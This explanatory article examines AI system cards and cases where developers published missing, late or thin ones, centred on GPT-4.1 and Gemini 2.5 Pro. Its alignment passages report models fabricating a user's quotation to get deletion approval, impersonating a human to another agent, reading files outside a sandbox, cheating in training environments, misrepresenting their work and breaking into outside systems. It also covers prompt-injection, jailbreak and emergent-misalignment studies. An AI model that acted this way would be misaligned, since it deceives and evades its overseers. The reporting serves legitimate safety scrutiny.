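# Missing, delayed and minimal system cards at frontier AI launches and updates

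## What a system card is and when it is expected

A system card is a public report in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model explains how it tested the model for safety, what it found and what safeguards it added. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually publish one with each major new model. Customers read system cards before building on a model, and researchers and regulators use them to learn what the model could do if misused. Most of the testing happens inside the company before release, so the card is often the only detailed account of the testing available to outsiders.

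By custom, the card appears on launch day, when people outside the company can first use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes this as the company's practice for every release. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would give the test details in a system card at launch. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would publish such reports on significant new models. Some laws now require them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a public report when a developer deploys a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the rules that also require private periodic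 reports.

### From the model card to the system card

The idea began with much smaller models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers release every trained machine-learning model with a record of one or two pages. The team, mostly at Google, worried about bias. Researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition products made more errors on darker-skinned women, but only after the products were in use. A model card would therefore break down test results by sex, age, skin type and combinations of these. The template's nine headings include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper includes two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

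The model card template from Mitchell and colleagues has a line for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, so that readers can match a known bug to the right version. The section on model details need not reveal proprietary training techniques. The template has no heading for weapons or cyberattacks. The developer of a smile detector can list its intended uses, but users can ask a large language model to do almost anything. That pushed developers to test for the harm a model could do as well as for how evenly it performs across groups of people.

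The name "system card" originally referred to a different kind of document. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) used it for documents that explained to ordinary users how AI products such as Instagram's feed choose what to show them. System cards for frontier models more closely resemble the one OpenAI attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had asked outside experts to look for flaws in the model as an adversary would, a practice known as red teaming. The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI conceded that the exercise did not comprehensively evaluate all possible risks.

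Strictly, a model card covers the model alone, while a system card also covers the filters, instructions and other software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws this distinction but notes that developers blur it in practice. The distinction matters for products such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical model weights, the numbers that training produces. Fable 5.1 has extra filters on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available to vetted users. A description of the weights alone would not distinguish the two. Google still prefers the older name, "model card", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists dozens of them, describing them as simple overviews of a model's design and evaluation. They serve the same purpose as other companies' system cards.

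Disputes over system cards often involve two other kinds of document, technical reports and safety frameworks. A technical report is a research paper on how a developer built a model and how well it performs. It may include a safety card, as GPT-4's did, or very little on safety. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out in advance which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer reports in the system card how a particular model measured up. Anthropic also occasionally publishes a risk report on all its models. The August 2026 report covered risks as of July 15, so in the card for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic mostly had to explain what the new model changed.

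### How a developer makes a card

Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints or snapshots, and developers begin testing before the last one is saved. Anthropic tests several snapshots, then bases its final judgment on the version it plans to release and on the trend across the earlier ones. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. If the company trains the model further after testing it, it must either repeat the tests, which can cause delay, or publish scores for a version it won't release.

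Tests with people are harder to repeat than automated ones. For one biology exercise, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models, gave them 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease, and had independent experts grade the plans. The company says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not advance the frontier. Participants in its human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a version without safeguards, so that refusals would not interfere. Anthropic probably used an earlier snapshot because expert panels cannot wait for the final version if the card is to be ready by launch.

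Outside testing also takes time, because testers need access to a nearly finished model and their findings may need investigating. One of Anthropic's partners noticed that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was supposed to work in. The partner then searched its older records, found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same, and fixed the sandbox.

Developers add safeguards late in the process, and these can change test results. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In one test of resistance to malicious instructions during coding work, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and all the successful attacks were against it. The published Fable 5.1 score therefore measured Opus 4.8 almost entirely, though it did reflect what users of the product would encounter. A developer that adjusts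 its filters in the last week before launch may have to run such tests again. Work on safeguards can also delay the model itself, as when OpenAI slowed parts of Astra's development for several weeks to strengthen them after earlier unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

Staff then write the card, correct errors, and remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of one chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate, which is weak evidence because Anthropic trained the model. Its list of omissions is more informative. The list included two further incidents that the draft covered only in aggregate, and Anthropic replied that it could not describe them without approval from the outside partners who had observed them. Needing such approval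 can delay a card or leave it incomplete.

Publishing a system card only requires posting a file, so a developer that has finished every earlier step can do it on launch day with almost no extra work. But an outsider who finds no card cannot tell whether the company is still testing, is still writing, or has decided not to publish.

### What a full card of 2026 contains

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and has eight main chapters and an appendix.

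| Chapter | What it covers | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Training data, versions tested, outside testers | Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harm from the model's own actions | Could help a person with basic training make a known weapon; below the threshold for novel ones |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws, filters against misuse | Strongest cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
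| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, self-harm, political bias | Bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of the model as an agent; prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | A strengthened automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on coding tasks, and in 12.80% with an added layer of detection |
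| Alignment assessment | Lying, cheating on tasks, evading oversight | Slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, better than Claude Mythos 5 |
| Model welfare assessment | The model's apparent preferences and distress | A mildly positive view of its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and other fields | Ahead of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most |

The second chapter matters most for judging catastrophic risk, and it is useful because it shows how Anthropic got from test scores to conclusions. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but even a "low concern" rating required all ten. Biology experts who used the model gave it a median of 2 on a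 scale from 0 to 4, on which 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons. Readers can dispute that conclusion because the chapter reports the scores and the experts' disagreement. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

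Much of the alignment chapter describes things the model did that nobody asked for, which would have surprised a reader of the 2018 proposal. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and it found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation from the user. In another, a subordinate agent refused to post a code review without a direct human order, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent with a message that impersonated the human. The monitoring found no openly malicious acts or long-running deception.

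Some training tasks were also flawed. They presented the model with a login screen but no password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic built a separate test for this behavior and found that every Claude model it had in production tried to get past the login in every trial. Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of trials. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments encouraged or allowed such cheating. Anthropic removed those environments from future training runs, but this did not fix the model it was releasing. Customers learned about the problem from the card. Anthropic also acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught the recent incidents.

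Other companies also report on misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model misrepresented its work 17% of the time on coding tasks with a hidden obstacle, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's monitorability, roughly how well overseers can follow what it is doing, had fallen since GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company's safety summary for Astra reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol did.

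The format seems fairly settled, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on November 9. Within two days the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards, had published a long commentary on their card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The chapters it covers follow much the same order as before. The practice extends beyond a few American firms. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, covers 28 cards from nine developers, including Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

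### Four ways a card can fall short

A card is *missing* when outsiders can use a model but its developer has published no card for it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, audits 14 widely used image and video generators and reports no public card for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. The paper cautions that a missing card doesn't show that a company lacks safeguards, since it can have them without documenting them.

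A *late* card appears after launch day. Until the developer publishes it, outsiders can't tell it from a missing one. Measuring the delay requires the date the card first appeared, which can be hard to find. Google DeepMind's list, for example, gives one date per card, and nearly all of them are update dates. An update doesn't make a card late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on launch day, June 9. Two days later the company corrected several errors, including a wrong model name on several charts, and listed the changes at the front of the card.

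A *thin* card is published, possibly on time, but omits information a reader would need to check the developer's judgment. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which looks at models whose weights anyone can download, describes a common pattern in which the developer warns that the model may generate harmful content but gives no test method, observed failures or conditions under which the safeguards break down. A 200-page card can still be thin if it omits the most important test, while two pages could be enough to fully describe a smile detector.

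Finally, a card may describe a different version of the model from the one people use. The difference may be in the checkpoint, as with Anthropic's biology panels, or in the settings. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting of GPT-5, which runs the same model with more computation in parallel, because it considered the ordinary results a strong proxy. That is plausible for the model's ordinary behavior but less obviously so for dangerous abilities, which extra computation might improve. Mismatches can also be accidental. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests Anthropic's models, discovered that some runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before it answered. A card that was right at launch can also go out of date, because developers keep changing models that are already in use. OpenAI cautioned in the GPT-5 card that its comparison figures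 for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the scores it had published when those models launched.

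## Which models need a card: GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, with no system card and no plan to write one, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether that justifies the omission depends on what "frontier" means and whether only frontier models need cards.

### The launch and the reaction

GPT-4.1 came in full, mini and nano sizes. At first only developers could use it, through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* (2025) stated that the new models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". Its main evidence was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in software projects. GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks, against 33.2% for GPT-4o, 38.0% for GPT-4.5 and 49.3% for o3-mini, a model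 trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 for building agents and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July, because GPT-4.1 matched or beat it on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

By the next morning OpenAI had still published no card. Its spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch, in a statement that AllSides reprinted in part, that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would get no separate card. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* (2025) reports that a spokesperson later defended the decision by citing the promises that developers had made to the White House in July 2023 and the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, dated April 15, the day after the launch.

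Critics objected for different reasons. Mowshowitz accepted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* (2025) that the model added very little risk to what was already on the market. He guessed that OpenAI's testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, the reasoning models it released two days later. But he disliked the precedent. OpenAI had not written even one sentence saying that it had run its usual tests and found no added risk, so he could only assume that it had.

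Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security firm SplxAI, told CyberScoop that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to GPT-4o and should have expected businesses to adopt it widely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, commented on the new framework, not on GPT-4.1 itself. He granted that people could disagree about whether a company must test fine-tuned models (existing models it has trained further), but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off an earlier commitment.

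### What OpenAI published in May

OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on May 14, only a month after releasing the model. Paying subscribers got GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-4o mini for all users, including those on the free tier. Michelle Pokrass, who led research on the later stages of training, said users had asked for GPT-4.1, VentureBeat reported.

The same day, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of safety scores for many of its models. The hub covers four kinds of text-based test: requests for forbidden content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. VentureBeat reported GPT-4.1's scores, which the table compares with those for three older models in the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025. Higher is better in every row.

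| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers, standard requests | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder requests | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Resists jailbreaks in StrongReject, an academic benchmark | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Obeys the system's instructions over the user's | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
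| Answers questions about people correctly (PersonQA) | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

OpenAI ran these tests at different times and regularly revises them, so small gaps mean little. The first row no longer separates the models, and eWeek noted that most models on the hub scored about 0.99 there. GPT-4.1 most clearly did worse than GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was urging developers to replace, on StrongReject. This test measures how safely a model responds to the most effective tenth of known jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

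The hub was useful, but it did not replace a card. OpenAI described the scores as a subset of its testing and asked readers to consider them alongside its system cards and its assessments of severe risks, but it had published neither for GPT-4.1. None of the hub's four kinds of test measures how much a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the hub showed that GPT-4.1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o but not what it could do once jailbroken.

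### Three meanings of "frontier"

**Most capable overall** is the meaning of "frontier" in the 2023 commitments, which OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* (2023) reproduces. Commitments about particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This passage sets the scope of the commitments, including the promise to publish, though CyberScoop took it to be about where OpenAI would spend its testing resources.

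GPT-4.1 was not the most capable model of April 2025. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 87.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while GPT-4.1 solved 48.1%. The older o1 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 66.3%.

But the commitments refer to models more powerful than "any currently released models", followed by a list that starts with GPT-4. GPT-4.1 almost certainly qualifies if "currently" means July 2023, but not if it means the day of each new launch. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used GPT-4 as the point of comparison when it analyzed the text in July 2023 (CNAS, 2023). OpenAI's defense depends on the second reading, under which a model can be far more powerful than any that existed when the companies signed and still require no report, as long as a better one is already out.

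**Above a computing threshold.** Legislators tend to define "frontier" by the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53, for example, counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. A regulator can apply such a rule before anyone has tested the model, but the rule measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure for GPT-4.1, so outsiders cannot determine whether it passes the threshold. Its low price suggests that it is cheap to run, but that is little evidence of how much computation went into training it.

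Defining "frontier" as **able to pose new risks** comes closest to the test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not addressed in an earlier report on its safeguards. The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The lower threshold in each, called High, is demanding. For biology, the model must give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI also promises in the framework to publish test results for "major deployments". In the section on which models to test, it gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term.

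A small, cheap model tuned to find flaws in software might beat all its predecessors at that task without being the most capable model overall. Its training run would probably fall far below any computing threshold. It could still pose a new risk, but only the third meaning covers it, and then only if somebody checks. OpenAI's framework covers smaller or updated models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Under a footnote, however, models derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe capability has jumped, and an unexpected jump is hard to notice without running the tests. When coverage is unclear, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

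| Meaning of "frontier" | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | Small model that excels at one dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable overall | No, unless the yardstick is July 2023 | No, by OpenAI's account | No |
| Above a computing threshold | Undisclosed | Probably | Probably not |
| Able to pose new risks | Probably not, for severe harm | OpenAI's tests found no significant increase | Yes, if someone tests for it |

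### The sentence that disappeared from the GPT-4.5 card

GPT-4.5 belongs in the table because OpenAI had used the same words about it a few weeks earlier. In the system card dated February 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* (2025), reported that the updated card linked from the launch post no longer contained the sentence. The original file does contain it, at the start of the chapter on severe risks, but the evidence for its removal is Lambert's account.

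OpenAI and Lambert disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model largely because OpenAI defined the term by capability and Lambert by scale. The model scored below o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for severe risks. But it was the largest model the general public had ever been able to try, and Lambert estimated, with wide error bars, that training it took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-4. He concluded that it was a frontier model but not an exciting release.

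OpenAI wrote a full system card for GPT-4.5 in February, although it called the model "not a frontier model." It tested whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, gave the outside evaluator METR seven days with an earlier checkpoint, and rated the overall risk medium. In April, OpenAI gave not being a frontier model as the reason GPT-4.1 had no card. It also told API customers to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1, which moved them from a model with a card to one without.

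### No new capability, so no new risk, so no card?

OpenAI did not set out its argument in full, but its statements imply three premises:

1. GPT-4.1 can do nothing that released models cannot already do.
2. A model that can do nothing new creates no new risk.
3. A model that creates no new risk needs no card.

The claim about capability is fair when GPT-4.1 is compared with the industry as a whole, but weaker when it is compared with OpenAI's own products. GPT-4.1 could take in a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) at once, up from 128,000 for GPT-4o, but Google's Gemini models had offered that for a year, as Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *GPT-4.1*. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, however, GPT-4.1 beat every other model in OpenAI's launch table, including the reasoning models. Skill with software is relevant to two of the three areas the framework tracks,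 cybersecurity and AI research.

GPT-4.1 was probably well short of the thresholds. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini that same week, it reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found neither model at the High level in any area. That is good indirect evidence about GPT-4.1 only if o3 was at least as capable in every area that matters, and OpenAI published nothing on GPT-4.1 that would let a reader check this.

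The inference from capability to risk is weaker. Mowshowitz noted that lower cost and higher speed can create effectively new risks by making some kinds of misuse practical or profitable for the first time. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens at launch, GPT-4.1 cost $2, and GPT-4.1 nano cost 10 cents. Willison calculated that nano could describe 4,310 photographs for just under a dollar. That low price matters more to a spammer or fraudster than skill at graduate-level science. Risk also depends on how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work, and both can differ between models with similar benchmark scores.

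Even if the risk is no higher, there may still be something to report. The framework concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A business using GPT-4.1 in a customer-service product has to worry about smaller problems. Under the 2023 commitments, a report should also cover a model's limitations, suitable uses, and effects on fairness and bias.

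OpenAI could reasonably reply that full cards take scarce staff time and that it was releasing models more often than before. But the framework relies on scalable automated tests to handle frequent releases, and their results could fill a short card, though Mowshowitz would have accepted a single sentence.

### What outsiders found in GPT-4.1

SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 within weeks of its release. Its researchers had built a simulated financial-advice chatbot on GPT-4o, using a prompt with 11 security rules, and they ran the same prompt on GPT-4.1. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old prompt did not help and sometimes made the results worse. A prompt written from scratch did better but took the team four to five hours.

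SplxAI sells this kind of testing, and its comparison favored GPT-4o because the team had written the prompt for that model. The result is best read as a measure of what happens when a business swaps models without rewriting its instructions, as many would. OpenAI knew about the underlying trait and warned in its launch post that GPT-4.1 could be more literal, advising developers to be explicit. But it presented this as a prompting tip, and a card would have been the natural place to explain that old safety instructions might stop working.

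Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. When they then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored, some of the answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended hiring a hitman. They call this emergent misalignment.

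GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after this training and never before it. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker recent models showed almost no effect. Training GPT-4o on secure code did not produce the effect, nor did training it on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class. The effect therefore seems to come from the apparent intent behind the examples, not from the flawed code alone.

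Diluting the bad examples in training data does not necessarily remove misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They trained three copies of each model per mixture and asked eight standard questions 100 times each. With up to 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers less than 2.1% of the time and would have seemed safe. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples, the rate rose to 31.2% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 43.3% for the one trained on 90%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 22.3% and 25.0%.

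Other work suggests that the weakness isn't unique to GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that the same training reduced alignment in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where a measure of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but its title suggests that excessive training is the cause. Across open models from four families, those that began better aligned deteriorated more, but this may only be because they are more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

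A card in April 2025 would probably not have included this finding. Betley's team had published its first results, on GPT-4o, only weeks earlier, and the effect appears after a customer fine-tunes the model, not in GPT-4.1 as shipped. But the finding weakens the inference from "no new capability" to "no new risk". OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as an improved GPT-4o, yet after identical fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 misbehaved more than twice as often. OpenAI's own framework lists enabling fine-tuning as a change that can bring an existing model back into scope.

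### OpenAI's practice since

GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, and remained available through the API after that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Since releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI has mostly documented lesser models in a larger related model's card. The GPT-5 card also covers the mini and nano versions, and it lists GPT-4.1 nano, which never had a card, as a predecessor. GPT-5.2 has no wholly separate card either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers it and describes its safeguards as largely the same as those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In autumn 2026, OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

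This is an improvement on April 2025 because readers at least have a document to open, though an addendum may leave much of the detail to the original card. OpenAI has also written separate cards for models that are not its most powerful. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the quick-answering version of GPT-5.5, covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health advice. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the company's recent cards and addenda, but not the models that have none.

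## When a release counts as a launch: Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental" models

Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on the main benchmarks, so it could not have denied that this was a frontier model. It published no system card at the March 2025 release because it labeled the model "experimental" and planned a full report for when it declared the model finished. Outsiders began using Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and got a first, short card on April 16, 22 days later. Whether that card was late depends on whether an experimental release counts as a launch.

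### From release to report

In Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) reported that the model topped LMArena, a leaderboard based on human preferences, "by a significant margin". Developers could try it that day in Google AI Studio, the company's website for building with its models, and subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced plan could select it in the Gemini app.

The post contained nothing about safety. Within days, Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google was now offering a model it ranked above theirs. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by the time of publication.

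On March 29, Google opened the model to all Gemini app users for free because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", Android Authority (2025) reported. On April 4, it began selling access through its API under a new label, "public preview". Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro* said the free experimental version would stay available.

| Date in 2025 | Days since March 25 | Who could use the model | What Google had published on safety |
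|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Developers in AI Studio, paying Gemini subscribers | Nothing |
| March 29 | 4 | Also all other Gemini app users, free | Nothing |
| April 4 | 10 | Also developers paying for heavy use | Nothing |
| April 16 | 22 | The same groups | A six-page card |
| April 28 | 34 | The same groups | A revised card that mentions outside testers |
| May 9 | 45 | The same groups, with a new version since May 6 | A 17-page card with results on severe risks |
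| June 17 | 84 | General availability | The technical report |
| June 27 | 94 | General availability | The latest revision of the card |

### Google's reason and the replies

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that the report still had not appeared a week later. On April 3, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release experimental, according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a campaign group.

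The card itself, when it came, set out a schedule. Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and the next would follow the general availability of the 2.5 series. The company rejected any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments as "inaccurate", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. (British lawmakers made that charge again in August, in a letter covered by Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).)

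It is reasonable for a developer to wait before publishing a long report, but Google's May revision shows that a developer can keep a card up to date while a model changes. Google replaced the March version on May 6 and the May version on June 5, so a long report written in March would have described a model that customers were about to lose. A single report at the end also lets a company compare the whole family at once. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) announced the May 6 version a couple of weeks ahead of schedule, and Google updated the card three days later. Google ran its automated content tests, the child-safety tests and some of the cybersecurity tests on the new version, then argued that the March results still held for the other areas of severe risk.

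Critics objected to both the card's timing and its content. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, saw two possible explanations for the timing. Either Google had not finished its safety tests when it released the model, and perhaps still had not, or it had finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users. He also worried about the rule of one report per model family, because fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model. The fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 support this claim.

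Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, objected that the report was so sparse, and came so long after the launch, that it was impossible to check whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project noted that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Both comments appear in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

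### What the April card contained

About two of the six pages in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) cover performance benchmarks. The safety results consist of five automated scores and a general statement that the model rarely broke Google's content rules. Google gave each score only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. On text prompts, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules 3.6 percentage points less often. Without either model's rate, a reader could not tell whether the violation rate had fallen from 5% to 1.4% or from 50% to 46.4%.

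Google listed only two safety limitations, both faults of excess caution. The model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". The card's only line relevant to weapons or hacking was a bullet point listing evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework among the tests Google had run. According to Gülen, critics said the card did not mention the Framework at all. The bullet point is in a copy dated April 16, so either they missed it or Google added it soon afterward. Their complaint still holds in substance, because the copy includes no results from those evaluations. Google said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

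### What readers learned later

The Framework defines *critical capability levels*, points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. They cover four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and deceptive behavior by the model. Google sets an *alert threshold* well below each level. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will stay under the critical level.

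The results were in the card by May 9. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated that day, corrects earlier figures for the March version, which suggests that the results first appeared in the April 28 revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels, but it had crossed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1", the level at which a model cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less of what they would cost with the AI tools of 2024. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach that level, and it was already testing more often and speeding up its safeguards in response.

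This was the most important safety finding about the model, and it was missing from the April card. By the time Google published it, anyone with the Gemini app had been able to use the model for at least a month. The finding is based on the scores below, from exercises in which the model tries to hack a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. "Hard" means hard for an experienced security professional.

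| Exercises solved | March version | May version | June report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key attack skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Key attack skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Key attack skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Autonomous hacking, easy | 75 of 76 | Not repeated | 74 of 76 |
| Autonomous hacking, medium | 10 of 13 | Not repeated | 11 of 13 |
| Autonomous hacking, hard | 1 of 13 | Not repeated | 1 of 13 |

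The June figures come from the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), where Google describes the model's aptitude at the hard attack skills as surprisingly high. The rise from four to six solved exercises out of twelve is small, and Google counted an exercise as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model got 30 to 50 attempts at each exercise, while the other models in the comparison got 10 to 30, so the extra attempts may explain part of its apparent lead over earlier models.

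Other results also changed between documents. In the May card, Google rescored the March version with revised tests. That version's improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points on text prompts, but shrank from 4.2 to 0.8 on image prompts and from 12.6 to 4.3 on following instructions safely. Google warned that the two sets of results were not comparable. In the June report, the model did slightly worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro on image prompts, though Google's reviewers judged none of the failures egregious.

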